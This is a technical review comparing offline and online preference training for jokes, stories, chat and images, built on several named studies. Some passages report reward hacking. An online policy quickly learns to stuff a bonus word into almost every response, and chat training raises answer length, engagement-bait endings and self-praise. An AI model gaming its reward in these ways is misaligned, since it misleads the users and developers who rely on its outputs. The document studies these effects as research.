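An online run generates responses at every step, so the developer can track their length, entropy and format with almost no extra computation. An offline run can fail unnoticed for hours while its loss improves, because it generates no responses to inspect. The developer can catch this by regularly generating a small sample. For example, 200 responses every 100 steps is less than 1 per cent of what an online run generates when it samples eight responses to each of 32 prompts per step.

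Looking at samples is less useful when the score itself is wrong. When an online policy exploits its reward model, the reward curve rises, so the developer needs a second measure without the same bias. Likelihood displacement is also harder to judge in creative work. Razin and colleagues could count refusals, but no test that simple shows whether the probability lost by a good story has gone to a better one.

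Offline failures are usually easier to diagnose and quicker to undo, because the data stays the same between runs. Anand and colleagues' ten-epoch runs took between 35 minutes and six and a half hours on one GPU, so trying several learning rates was practical.

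## What changes when there is no single correct answer

A program can mark a maths answer right or wrong, but a joke or story has to be judged by people, whose tastes differ, or by models trained to imitate them. This weakens the training signal for both offline and online methods. The goal also changes, because a good joke writer should be able to write many kinds of joke and please readers who disagree about what is funny.

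### How often raters and judges agree

Ajayi and Mitra asked three people to pick the funnier joke in each of 60 pairs, without telling them which models had written the jokes. All three made the same choice in 31.7 per cent of pairs, compared with the 25 per cent expected from coin flips. On average, any two raters agreed on about 54 per cent of pairs. The raters were master's students in computing, chosen from 12 candidates partly because their answers agreed with other people's, so a random group might agree less.

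Llama 3.3 70B, the judge that had ranked the training jokes, matched the majority in 35 of the 60 pairs, or 58.3 per cent. Ajayi and Mitra call this well above chance, but a judge that guessed would do at least as well about one time in eight. They also report a Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.41 for the raters and judge together. With two options per pair, their other figures imply a value below 0.1.

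The judge agreed much more closely with another model. Llama and Qwen 2.5 72B each ranked 15 joke-writing models, and put 98 of the 105 pairs in the same order. Each ranking averages thousands of verdicts, which reduces random noise but not a bias that both judges share.

Agreement is higher on more practical questions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, had people and GPT-5 nano compare answers to questions about engineering and cooking. The people agreed with one another 69 to 77 per cent of the time, and with GPT-5 nano 62 to 80 per cent of the time.

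The largest test for stories, *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), uses votes from Reddit. It contains 2,480 pairs of human-written stories, one with clearly more votes than the other. The winner always appeared later than the loser, so it hadn't had more time to gather votes, and the researchers balanced the pairs for length. They also trained reward models on 43,827 older pairs.

| Judge | Agreement with Reddit votes (%) |
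|---|---:|
| Best trained reward model | 78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70 |
| Gemma 3 12B, prompted | 66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, prompted | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 58 |

One kind of trained reward model was less accurate, at 72 per cent, when it wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, although doing so often helps in maths.

Fein and colleagues also tested the best reward model on new stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The model ranked 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowd workers compared the top story with the bottom one. They preferred the top story 57 per cent of the time and the bottom one 41 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. These figures aren't fully comparable with those in the table, which use vote totals that smooth out individual tastes. But the new test is closer to how a judge is used in online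 training, and the reward model performed poorly even on stories from opposite ends of its own ranking.

### What an unreliable judge does to each approach

Online training makes the judge's task harder as the policy improves. Suppose the quality of goldfish poems and the judge's errors in scoring them follow bell curves of the same width. The judge then picks the better of two poems 75 per cent of the time. If training removes the weakest poems and halves the variation in quality, the judge is right only 65 per cent of the time, even though its errors are no larger than before.

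In practice the judge's errors may also grow, because the policy starts to write poems unlike those the developer tested the judge on. Tang and colleagues saw their labeller lose accuracy in this way. If the judge overrates poems that end with a moral, online training can lead the policy to write more of them.

More labels reduce only the effect of random errors. A judge that is right 58 per cent of the time needs about 17 times as many comparisons as one that is right 78 per cent of the time to show a preference equally clearly. An online system can collect the extra comparisons cheaply, but they won't correct a judge's consistent bias towards writing that has a moral.

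With a fixed dataset, the raters stay the same and the policy learns the same wrong labels on every pass, but its outputs can't lead to new ones. The developer can also clean the data before training, which can matter more than having more of it. Fein and colleagues trained a small reward model on about 395,000 story pairs without checking which story appeared first, and its accuracy levelled off at 65 per cent, lower than when they trained the same model on the 43,827 cleaned pairs.

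However, stored labels may not reflect human taste. Ajayi and Mitra's fixed pairs record the preferences of Llama, the judge that their three raters barely supported.

### How training narrows the range of answers

The objective that offline and online training share can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in how often the model gives each kind of answer. Suppose the starting model tells ten kinds of joke equally often, and the reward model scores puns 0.3 higher than the rest. With β = 0.1, the best policy tells puns 69 per cent of the time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a single outcome to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. Its remedy is to divide each reward by the probability of the outcome. Without a KL penalty, two jokes with rewards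 of 2 and 1 would then appear in a ratio of two to one, whereas ordinary training would eventually produce only the first.

Online training can also make outputs less varied, because it can reinforce only what it samples. If all eight jokes in a group are puns, training on that group can't reward a good deadpan joke. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) describes the same process in image generation, where the policy converges on one high-scoring visual style. Entropy, which usually falls as outputs become less varied, doesn't give a warning there because the generator adds a fixed amount of random noise at each step, however similar its pictures become.

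In offline training, the preference pairs can narrow the range of styles a model learns. Ajayi and Mitra prompted models to write jokes in six comic styles, with an equal number in each. After Llama ranked the jokes, wordplay made up 5 per cent of the preferred jokes in the DPO pairs and 31 per cent of the rejected ones. Jokes in an anxious, overthinking style made up 28 per cent of the preferred jokes and 5 per cent of the rejected ones. The wordplay may have been worse, but a policy trained on these pairs could learn to avoid all wordplay, including good examples.

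*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) has the most detailed measurements. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras sampled 16 responses per prompt from successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table shows the average change in variety at each post-training stage over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the variety in the base model, which precedes these stages.

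| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Offline DPO | Online reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero, online training only | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The Think model lost most of its variety by imitating just two teacher models, so DPO had little left to remove. The Instruct model also learned from a broader set of teachers. It had more variety before DPO and lost more during DPO.

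For stories, the researchers estimated how many substantially different responses each set of 16 contained. The base model produced about 6.9, and the finished Think and Instruct models about 2.6. The finished models' wording was more varied, so they told similar stories in different words. Yet a judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. RL-Zero kept almost all of the base model's variety, but its stories won only about half of their comparisons.

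These results do not show that online training preserves variety better than DPO. The online stage of the Think and Instruct models came after DPO, when most of the variety had already gone, and it used rewards that a program could check. RL-Zero was not rewarded for good storytelling, so its stories were unlikely to change much. Even so, the results suggest that the source of the training data matters at least as much as the method. In their earlier study, Karouzos and colleagues similarly found that models lost variety when the preferred responses all came from a larger teacher model.

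*On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) offers a closer comparison, but in maths. Training only on responses from the current policy kept entropy higher and KL divergence lower than training on slightly older responses, even though only the run with older responses had an entropy bonus. Fresh data may therefore narrow a policy less than stale data. But a maths reward scores all correct solutions equally, so this result may not carry over to stories, where a judge prefers some good ones to others.

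Online training also lets a developer reward variety directly, by comparing the responses in a group. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes a version of GRPO that multiplies each response's quality score by a diversity score. A joke with a quality of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.2 would receive 0.18, less than the 0.30 for a joke with scores of 0.6 and 0.5. In *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), an image model trained online with a reward for varied faces scored 98.6 per cent on a measure of unique faces. A version trained to imitate the best picture in each newly generated group scored 73.0 per cent. Both versions used newly generated data, so the difference came from how they learned from it.

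A reward for variety works only if the model already produces some varied outputs. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) therefore trains a model on a wide range of creative writing before starting reinforcement learning. A developer using offline optimisation can choose unusual but good stories as the preferred responses, but the dataset is fixed, so it doesn't change when the policy begins to repeat itself.

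### What averaging does to minority tastes

Raters can disagree without anyone being wrong. Suppose 70 per cent of readers prefer a pun to a deadpan joke, and the starting model tells both equally often. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score difference is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. With β = 1, the best policy also tells the pun 70 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, it tells the pun 99.98 per cent of the time, so the other 30 per cent of readers hardly ever get the joke they prefer. In theory, DPO and online training have the same optimal policy, so fresh samples don't help the minority.

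Averaging can also produce circular preferences, which the Bradley-Terry rule can't represent. If one reader ranks three jokes A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) suggests using models that compare two responses directly, because these models don't have to place every response on one scale.

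A model that knows something about its user could serve both kinds of reader. In March 2026, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, argued that ordinary GRPO makes this difficult because some groups of users influence training more than others. In their example, each response either satisfies the user or doesn't, and p is the share that does. The average size of the advantage is then

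2 × √(p(1 − p))

This gives 1.0 for users satisfied half the time, but 0.6 for those satisfied 10 or 90 per cent of the time. Users who are hard to please therefore have less influence on the policy even when they are just as numerous, and less still if they are rare.

Wang and colleagues' method, P-GRPO, compares each response's score with past scores for the same kind of user, not with the scores of the other responses in its group. Suppose eight responses to a hard-to-please user all score 0.4. GRPO gives each an advantage of 0 because their scores are equal, so it reinforces none of them. If past responses to such users averaged 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, P-GRPO gives each an advantage of +1 and reinforces them all.

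Their example doesn't show this benefit, however. If p is the same for every prompt from a group of users, the past average and spread match those GRPO already uses, and each group's influence stays at 0.6 or 1.0. P-GRPO can help only when success varies from prompt to prompt.

P-GRPO's gains in tests were modest. When an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had to predict which film a person would watch next, P-GRPO raised its accuracy from 71.9 to 75.7 per cent in one comparison and from 63.8 to 65.8 per cent in another. In the first comparison, the gap between the best- and worst-served groups narrowed only from 12.5 to 11.3 points. Another personalised method reached almost the same accuracy but widened the gap to 23.2 points, so a better average can hide worse treatment of some users. Assigning people to groups at random removed P-GRPO's advantage.

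The researchers also tested an offline method, a version of DPO that takes account of the user's group. Its book reviews had a word overlap of 0.50 with real reviews, compared with 0.61 for both online methods. But the online policies were rewarded in training for overlap with reference reviews, so the test favoured them. It also doesn't show which reviews the users would have preferred.

One advantage of fixed data is that it preserves real disagreements for later runs to use, provided the developer records who made each judgement. An online judge can only imitate the tastes described in its prompt or training data. It can apply them to any new response, but a judge that predicts the majority's favourite joke poorly may be no better at predicting a minority's.

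### Is judging easier than producing?

Swamy and colleagues offer a general explanation for why online training does better even when its reward model learns from the same stored pairs. They proved that online and offline training reach the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards. But they argue that in practice a good reward model is often simpler than a good policy, and so easier to learn from limited data.

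In a maze, for example, recognising a good route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires choosing the right turn at every junction. Online training first learns the simple judge, then looks for a policy that the judge scores highly. Offline training has to find a good policy directly, from a much larger set of possibilities.

The researchers tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using the DPO loss and the same settings for offline and online training. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and a reward model trained on the original preference pairs picked the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, online training beat offline training by about 10 to 12 points, whether the researchers used all or only part of the original preference data.

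Online training's advantage didn't come simply from more training pairs, since nearly tripling the number of prompts used for it barely helped. When the stored summaries came from the starting model itself, a first round of online training only matched offline DPO, but a round that began from the offline policy still improved that policy. Much smaller reward models were about as good as large ones at picking the best summary, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

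The theory predicts that online training's advantage will disappear when judging is as hard as writing. To test this, Swamy and colleagues first cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing almost as simple as judging. Online training then added only about 1 point. Next, they scored full summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words match a human-written reference in the same order. A perfect judge would have to know the reference for every post, and could then write the summary by copying it. Online training did not raise the score, although there was still room to improve, since another pass of offline DPO raised it slightly.

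These results fit the theory, but they also have other possible explanations. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. A reward model that was not trained on the reference for a new post will also judge summaries of that post poorly, and no account of online training predicts a gain from a poor reward model. Razin and colleagues' experiment with routes through a network also counts against part of the theory, because their implicit reward model learned to check routes almost perfectly but could not produce one.

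Judging jokes and stories is probably easier than writing them. People laugh at jokes they couldn't have written, and judging a story takes one decision, compared with the hundreds needed to write it. Swamy and colleagues expect online training to help more on tasks that need longer planning. In *LitBench*, one kind of trained reward model did about as well with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters as with 7 or 8 billion. This resembles the result for summaries and suggests that the part of readers' taste these models can learn is fairly simple.

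Judging subjective work may not be much easier than producing it, because a reward model has to predict other people's reactions, while a reader only has to know their own. In Ajayi and Mitra's study, each rater picked the joke they found funnier, and the judge matched just 52.4 per cent of the individual votes. Looking for obvious mistakes isn't enough either. When Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories, they found that the winners often had a twist or surprising humour, but the losers weren't generally marked by grammatical errors or incoherence. A judge may need much of the knowledge required to invent a fresh twist in order to recognise one.

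A simple judge can also be easy to learn because it leaves out much of what readers value. A policy that scores well with such a judge has solved the problem if the task is a maze, but in fiction it may have learned one reliable formula, as the similar stories from Olmo 3 suggest.

Online training probably helps a model that writes weak stories more than one that already writes strong ones. A judge can tell a confusing story from a clear one more easily than it can rank two accomplished ones, and readers are also more likely to agree about the first pair.

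## Results on jokes, stories, chat and images

Ajayi and Mitra's joke-writing experiment is the most detailed test of fixed preference data on humour. It has no online version, so it can show what offline training adds to imitation, but not whether training on fresh jokes would have added more. In studies that include both kinds of training, online training has a clear lead in chat, but its results in creative writing and images are mixed.

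### Training on 24 ranked jokes

Ajayi and Mitra used Kimi-K2 and Qwen 2.5 32B to generate 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts. They fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, on the ten jokes per prompt that Llama 3.3 70B had ranked highest. Starting from the fine-tuned model, they tried DPO on pairs of one top-five and one bottom-five joke, and O-GRPO, their offline variant of GRPO, on all 24 jokes per prompt.

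Ajayi and Mitra tested the results on a benchmark they wrote, with 400 prompts in eight categories, including odd facts, everyday complaints, invented scenarios and news headlines. Fifteen models wrote a joke for each prompt, and a judge compared every pair of models on every prompt, making 42,000 comparisons. Ajayi and Mitra turned the verdicts into ratings on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of the time. They also ran a smaller test on 50 news headlines. The reasoning models in the table wrote out their ideas before giving the joke.

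| Model | 400 prompts, Llama judge | 400 prompts, Qwen judge | 50 headlines, Llama judge | 50 headlines, Qwen judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 643 | 703 | 673 | 713 |
| SFT | 1128 | 1132 | 1140 | 1194 |
| DPO | 1124 | 1138 | 1135 | 1203 |
| O-GRPO | 1071 | 1080 | 1090 | 1129 |
| SFT, with reasoning | 1085 | 1106 | 1050 | 1064 |
| DPO, with reasoning | 1117 | 1148 | 1031 | 1132 |
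| O-GRPO, with reasoning | 1056 | 1085 | 949 | 1029 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made by far the biggest difference. With Llama as the judge, the SFT model scored 485 points higher than the untrained model, which means it would win about 94 per cent of comparisons between the two. DPO then changed the score very little, with 95 per cent intervals on the 400 prompts of 1118 to 1138 for SFT and 1116 to 1135 for DPO. O-GRPO made the model worse, and the SFT model would beat the O-GRPO model about 58 per cent of the time.

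Ajayi and Mitra conclude that neither kind of preference training improves on SFT. Their results support this for the models that answer directly, but less so for the reasoning models. On the 400 prompts, DPO's rating for the reasoning models was 31 points above SFT's with Llama as judge and 42 points above with Qwen, and the intervals don't overlap in either case. Leads of that size mean winning about 54 to 56 per cent of comparisons. On the headlines, only Qwen rated DPO higher. Training on written-out reasoning had often produced jokes that explained themselves, so DPO may have had more to correct in the reasoning models.

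The researchers attribute the flat DPO result to a "data quality ceiling", meaning that preference training has little left to add after SFT on well-chosen jokes. But better jokes were still possible. Kimi-K2, one of the two models that wrote the training data, had a rating of 1260 and would beat the SFT model about 68 per cent of the time.

Another possible reason is that the policy learned details of the training pairs that were little help in predicting which new jokes the judge would prefer. In the training records, the DPO loss on evaluation pairs never fell below 0.742, although the training loss ended at 0.512. If the reference was the SFT model, as is usual, the loss started at 0.69, the value for a 50/50 guess, so DPO made the model's predictions on new pairs worse than guessing.

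The preferred and rejected jokes also differed in ways unrelated to humour. Kimi-K2 wrote 59 per cent of the preferred jokes and 40 per cent of the rejected ones, and its jokes averaged about 38 words, compared with 55 for Qwen's. DPO could lower its loss partly by making shorter jokes more likely.

### Why O-GRPO did worse

Despite its name, O-GRPO works quite differently from GRPO. It calculates each joke's advantage, A, in the usual way, but then turns the advantages into weights that add up to one:

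w_i = e^(A_i/T) / Σ_j e^(A_j/T)

The number T controls how unequal the weights are, and Ajayi and Mitra set it to 1. The loss for a prompt x is

−Σ_i w_i log π(y_i|x)

This is the supervised fine-tuning loss with a different weight for each joke. If three jokes are rated 1, 2 and 3, their advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and their weights are about 6, 21 and 72 per cent. GRPO would lower the probability of the worst joke, while O-GRPO raises it, but less strongly than it raises that of the best joke.

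Ajayi and Mitra attribute the poor result to skewed advantages, which had a median of −0.479. In their view, a few very good jokes raised the average, so most jokes received negative advantages and training mainly penalised weak jokes instead of reinforcing strong ones.

The formula rules out that kind of penalty, because e^(A/T) is positive even when the advantage is negative. Each of the 24 jokes has a positive weight, so every term in the loss pushes a joke's probability up. The advantages were also split almost evenly by sign, with 50.5 per cent negative. Since the median was −0.479, hardly any fell between −0.479 and zero.

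A simpler explanation is that O-GRPO taught the model to imitate worse jokes. SFT used only the top ten jokes, whereas O-GRPO also put some weight on the other fourteen. Ajayi and Mitra don't propose or test this explanation, but it follows from their formulas and fits an extra experiment they ran.

That experiment removed the skew by replacing the jokes' ratings with ranks. The best joke had an advantage of 1, the worst had −1, and the rest were evenly spaced between them. If skew had been the problem, the model should have improved, but its rating on the 50 headlines fell from 1093 to 955, and the intervals were far apart. At those ratings, the original O-GRPO model would beat the rank-based one about 69 per cent of the time.

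With ranks, the weights are the same for every prompt, so they are easy to work out:

| Jokes | Weight in SFT | Weight in rank-based O-GRPO |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best joke | 10% | 9.5% |
| Top ten | 100% | 66% |
| Other fourteen | 0% | 34% |
| Worse half | 0% | 26% |

The rank-based version gave the best joke almost the same weight as SFT did, but it gave a third of the total weight to jokes that SFT had left out. The original version probably gave those jokes less, because its advantages had a standard deviation of 1, compared with 0.6 for the rank-based ones, and a wider spread makes the weights more unequal. The rank-based version may have done worse because its weights were more equal.

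Ajayi and Mitra instead attribute the failure to forcing the advantages to be symmetric, which they argue penalised good jokes and rewarded bad ones. But ranking keeps the jokes in the same order, so a better joke always has a larger weight than a worse one. Halving T would be a simple test of the two explanations, because it would cut the worse half's share of the weight from 26 to 11 per cent without changing the symmetry. If imitation of weak jokes is the problem, the rating should recover.

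*From Perception to Punchline* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which covers memes, also uses the name GRPO for a loss similar to O-GRPO's. It trains a reward model to compare captions only for the same image template, because people judge humour more consistently within a template than across templates. It then ranks the captions by expected wins, the sum of each caption's chances of beating the others. A caption with a 70 per cent chance against one rival and 80 per cent against another has 1.5 expected wins. The published loss raises the log-probability of every caption in proportion to a weight based on this ranking, and adds a KL penalty. Because this method and O-GRPO are both weighted imitation, their results are little evidence of how well standard GRPO would work on humour.

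### What the joke experiment leaves open

A fair test of fresh data would have the SFT model generate new jokes during training, use the same judge to compare them, and keep the same DPO loss.

Larger models had written all of the fixed data, so it was off-policy. SFT had made the preferred jokes more likely under the student, but the student had never trained on the rejected ones. If the student rarely wrote jokes like the rejected ones, making those less likely would do little to improve its output. Pairs of the student's own jokes would have tested offline training more fairly.

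Ajayi and Mitra also used the judge's ranking to select the ten jokes per prompt for SFT, so DPO could add only what the model learned from the ranked differences between jokes. The experiment therefore shows that DPO added little to SFT on selected jokes, but preferences may still contribute to humour. Running SFT on randomly chosen jokes would have shown how much the selection helped.

The ranking may also have been rougher than Ajayi and Mitra's description of a complete tournament suggests. In the one example they print, the top three jokes are within 0.3 points of one another, the fourth is 34 points lower, and the bottom three are nearly level. Such uneven gaps are more likely if each joke played two or three matches than if it played the 23 of a full tournament. If the judge ran so few matches, each comparison took longer than a full tournament would imply, and one odd verdict could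 move a joke from the top group to the middle.

The human ratings provide almost no evidence about the training methods. The three raters saw only five pairs of jokes for each comparison (SFT with DPO, SFT with O-GRPO, and DPO with O-GRPO), and they often disagreed about which joke was funnier. The comparison of methods therefore relies on ratings by two language models, one of which had also ranked the training data.

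The researchers also trained the SFT model on 998 jokes by a professional stand-up comedian. Its rating on the 400 prompts fell from 1128 to 666, close to the untrained model's. The researchers suggest that material written for live delivery works badly when read. Llama's preferences as the judge may also have contributed, because it had selected everything in the original training set but had never ranked the comedian's jokes.

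### Chat and creative writing

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, mainly studied whether chat models should reason before they answer, but they also compared offline DPO with online PPO and GRPO on fairly even terms.

Bhaskar and colleagues used about 7,500 real user requests from WildChat and the same 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model for all three methods. For DPO, the starting model wrote eight responses to each request before training, while for PPO and GRPO the current policy wrote eight during training. Each method therefore used about 60,000 responses, and each trained for about 120 steps. The researchers call their DPO on-policy, which is true in the looser sense that the responses came from the model being trained, but it was offline.

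The experiments began with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model first had a short round of SFT on about 6,000 responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, with or without reasoning. This gives eight comparisons between the methods, and the table averages the published scores over all of them. The chat score combines WildBench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and the creative-writing score comes from 96 story chapters that GPT-4.1 marked out of 100.

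| Training | Chat | Creative writing |
|---|---:|---:|
| SFT only | 15.7 | 71.9 |
| SFT, then offline DPO | 23.8 | 75.9 |
| SFT, then online PPO | 31.2 | 77.0 |
| SFT, then online GRPO | 35.5 | 76.0 |

In chat, both online methods beat DPO in all eight comparisons. This matches Meta's chat results and those in *Humanline*, although Humanline's changes to the loss removed the length-corrected gap without fresh data.

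In creative writing, GRPO and DPO scored about the same on average. GRPO did better in six of the eight comparisons, by 1.3 to 5.9 points, but much worse in the two that used the base version of Qwen. That model scored 60.9 after GRPO and 70.5 after DPO without reasoning, and 65.7 and 74.8 with reasoning. In both cases, GRPO left the model slightly worse at stories than SFT had, even though the model's chat score rose by at least 15 points. One possible reason is that the reward model scored chat more accurately than fiction.

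The loss functions and settings also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresh data. DPO used β = 0.1, while the KL penalty in PPO and GRPO had a weight of 0.001, which probably let the online policies move further from their starting points. With the base models, DPO also used a lower learning rate. With the instruction-tuned models, GRPO used the same learning rate as DPO and still led in chat by 10 to 14 points, so the learning rate can't explain the whole gap.

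### When the starting model writes badly

Bhaskar and colleagues also trained the two base models without SFT. These models had learned to continue text but not to answer requests, so their first responses were poor. The table shows the creative-writing scores without reasoning.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 30.2 | 39.1 |
| Offline DPO | 26.1 | 38.3 |
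| Online PPO | 52.9 | 36.9 |
| Online GRPO | 47.5 | 50.7 |

DPO made both models slightly worse at stories, while GRPO improved both substantially. The coverage account predicts a result like this when the starting model rarely writes a good response. After SFT, when the starting model already wrote reasonable stories, the average difference between DPO and GRPO disappeared.

PPO trained on fresh responses and still failed with Qwen, so fresh responses alone weren't enough. Unlike GRPO, PPO needs a value network, and a poorly trained one could explain the failure, but Bhaskar and colleagues don't investigate the cause.

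### The reward model can outweigh fresh data

In the same study, replacing the reward model changed the results more than switching from DPO to GRPO did. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated online GRPO on the base Llama model, after SFT, with ArmoRM in place of Skywork. Without reasoning, the chat score dropped from 32.1 to 8.8 and the creative-writing score from 84.2 to 71.2. Online training with the weaker reward model thus did worse than offline DPO with the stronger one, Skywork, which had scored 19.3 and 78.3. ArmoRM had also labelled the responses in *Humanline*, where online training did help, so a reward model that works in one set-up may be inadequate in another.

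The choice of training requests also affected the chat score. With reasoning, the Llama model scored 35.4 when trained on WildChat requests and 25.5 when trained on a random sample of Tülu 3's instruction data, which contained a lot of maths and attempts to bypass safety rules.

Some of the chat gains may reflect what the reward model scores highly more than what users prefer. After GRPO without reasoning, the Llama model's answers were 166 words longer on average and had almost seven more bullet points. The share of answers ending with an offer or question meant to keep the user talking rose by 18 percentage points, and the share containing praise for the answer itself rose by 11. Bhaskar and colleagues didn't measure these features after DPO, so it is unclear whether online training increased them more than DPO would have.

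One experiment tested how quickly an online policy learns to exploit a flaw in its reward, by adding a bonus whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". Without reasoning, the share of responses with the word rose from 3 per cent to 95 per cent in 100 steps. With reasoning, it reached 96 per cent by step 70. A subtler flaw in a reward model for stories, such as scoring a certain kind of ending too highly, might spread through responses in the same way and be much harder to notice.

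The study's evidence that online training beat DPO comes from language-model judges; its human raters didn't compare the two. In a blind ranking of responses to 50 WildBench requests, the raters preferred the reasoning model trained with GRPO to the version without reasoning 62 per cent of the time, and to the much larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 60 per cent of the time. These results support reasoning before answering and suggest that online training produced good chat models.

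### Stories that people preferred

The storytelling study by Li and colleagues has stronger evidence from human evaluations that online training can improve creative work. Their model continued a story from a description of the characters, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next. They started with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained it further on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text, and fine-tuned it on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels. They used language models to write the outline and character descriptions from each excerpt.

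The next stage was online GRPO with their reward model, which writes analyses. On 500 pairs judged by professional screenwriters, this model matched the screenwriters' choices 68.3 per cent of the time, compared with 62.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 60.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A conventional reward model of the same size, which gave only a score, matched them 54.1 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

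People then compared the finished model's stories with those of other models on 300 new prompts.

| Compared with | Preferred the online-trained model | Tie | Preferred the other model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The model after SFT | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| GRPO with the conventional reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The storytelling result in the first row contrasts with the joke results, where neither preference method beat SFT when the model answered directly. The two studies differ in almost every other respect, including the task, the model's size and the judge. One likely reason for the contrast is that Ajayi and Mitra's judge had already chosen the jokes used for SFT, whereas the storytelling model's SFT data came from novels, and its reward model supplied new information during GRPO.

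Better judging accounts for much of the storytelling result. Li and colleagues also trained a version that differed only in using the conventional reward model, and people preferred the full version's stories 62.7 per cent of the time. The paper doesn't report how the conventional version compared with SFT alone, so online training with a judge only slightly better than chance may have added little.

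A second change weighted the rewards by the model's confidence. Failures produced with high confidence and successes produced with low confidence counted for more than usual, while successes produced with high confidence counted for half as much as usual. People preferred the result to a version with equal weights 58.9 per cent of the time, and training was more stable.

Li and colleagues had no offline preference-trained model, so they can't say whether fresh stories were necessary. The natural comparison would have been DPO on pairs written by the SFT model and labelled by the same reward model. Their published algorithm also adds a supervised loss on the novel excerpts to each online update, so the policy kept learning from fixed, human-written text while it trained on its own stories. This may have helped keep its style from drifting.

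### Images, where the loss reverses the result

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, directly compared online and offline data for two different losses by training Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates an image by removing random noise step by step. The probability of a finished image is hard to compute for such a model, so the DPO loss instead measures how accurately the policy predicts the noise in the preferred and rejected images, relative to the reference model.

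The offline runs used Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of images that people had compared on a website. In the online runs, the current policy produced eight images for each prompt. Five automatic scorers ranked them, and the images with the best and worst average ranks formed a pair. SFT used only the preferred image from a pair, while DPO used both. The same five scorers, with no human raters, then compared each trained model's images with the original model's.

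| Win rate against the original model (%) | SFT, offline | SFT, online | DPO, offline | DPO, online |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PickScore | 73.4 | 40.4 | 73.3 | 77.4 |
| HPSv2 | 80.7 | 46.6 | 69.8 | 82.5 |
| CLIP | 56.3 | 55.0 | 57.1 | 60.0 |
| ImageReward | 74.9 | 53.2 | 61.7 | 81.0 |
| Aesthetic score | 71.7 | 59.3 | 63.4 | 73.4 |
| Average | 71.4 | 50.9 | 65.1 | 74.8 |

Online data raised DPO's average win rate by almost 10 points and lowered SFT's by about 20. With offline data, SFT did better than DPO on four of the five measures, though the difference on PickScore was negligible.

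Hu and colleagues blame the quality of the online images. To save time, they had the policy generate each image in only ten steps, so even the best of eight could be rough. SFT trains the policy to copy the whole image, including its faults. DPO trains it on the difference between the best and worst images, so faults that both share have less influence. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by repeating online SFT with more steps. When Tang and colleagues used SFT on text, online data usually still helped, so imitation doesn't always produce the reversal.

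The results probably overstate online DPO's advantage, because the same five scorers selected its training pairs and rated its output, whereas people had labelled the offline pairs. A model trained this way could score well even if people saw no improvement. However, online SFT had the same advantage and still did far worse than offline SFT, so favourable scoring alone is not enough to make fresh data look good.

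The comparison also does not separate the effect of the images' age from the effects of their source and labels, because all three changed together. A cleaner test would use one fixed set of images generated by the starting model and labelled by the same five scorers.

The best image model was also trained against a different reference. Ordinary online DPO compares the policy with the original model. Hu and colleagues gave half the weight to the original model and half to the policy from the previous step, which raised the average win rate from 74.8 to 78.5 per cent. Putting most of the weight on the previous policy worked less well on most measures. Updating the reference also improved results in Humanline's chat experiments, but here the policy also benefited from keeping the original model as part of the reference.
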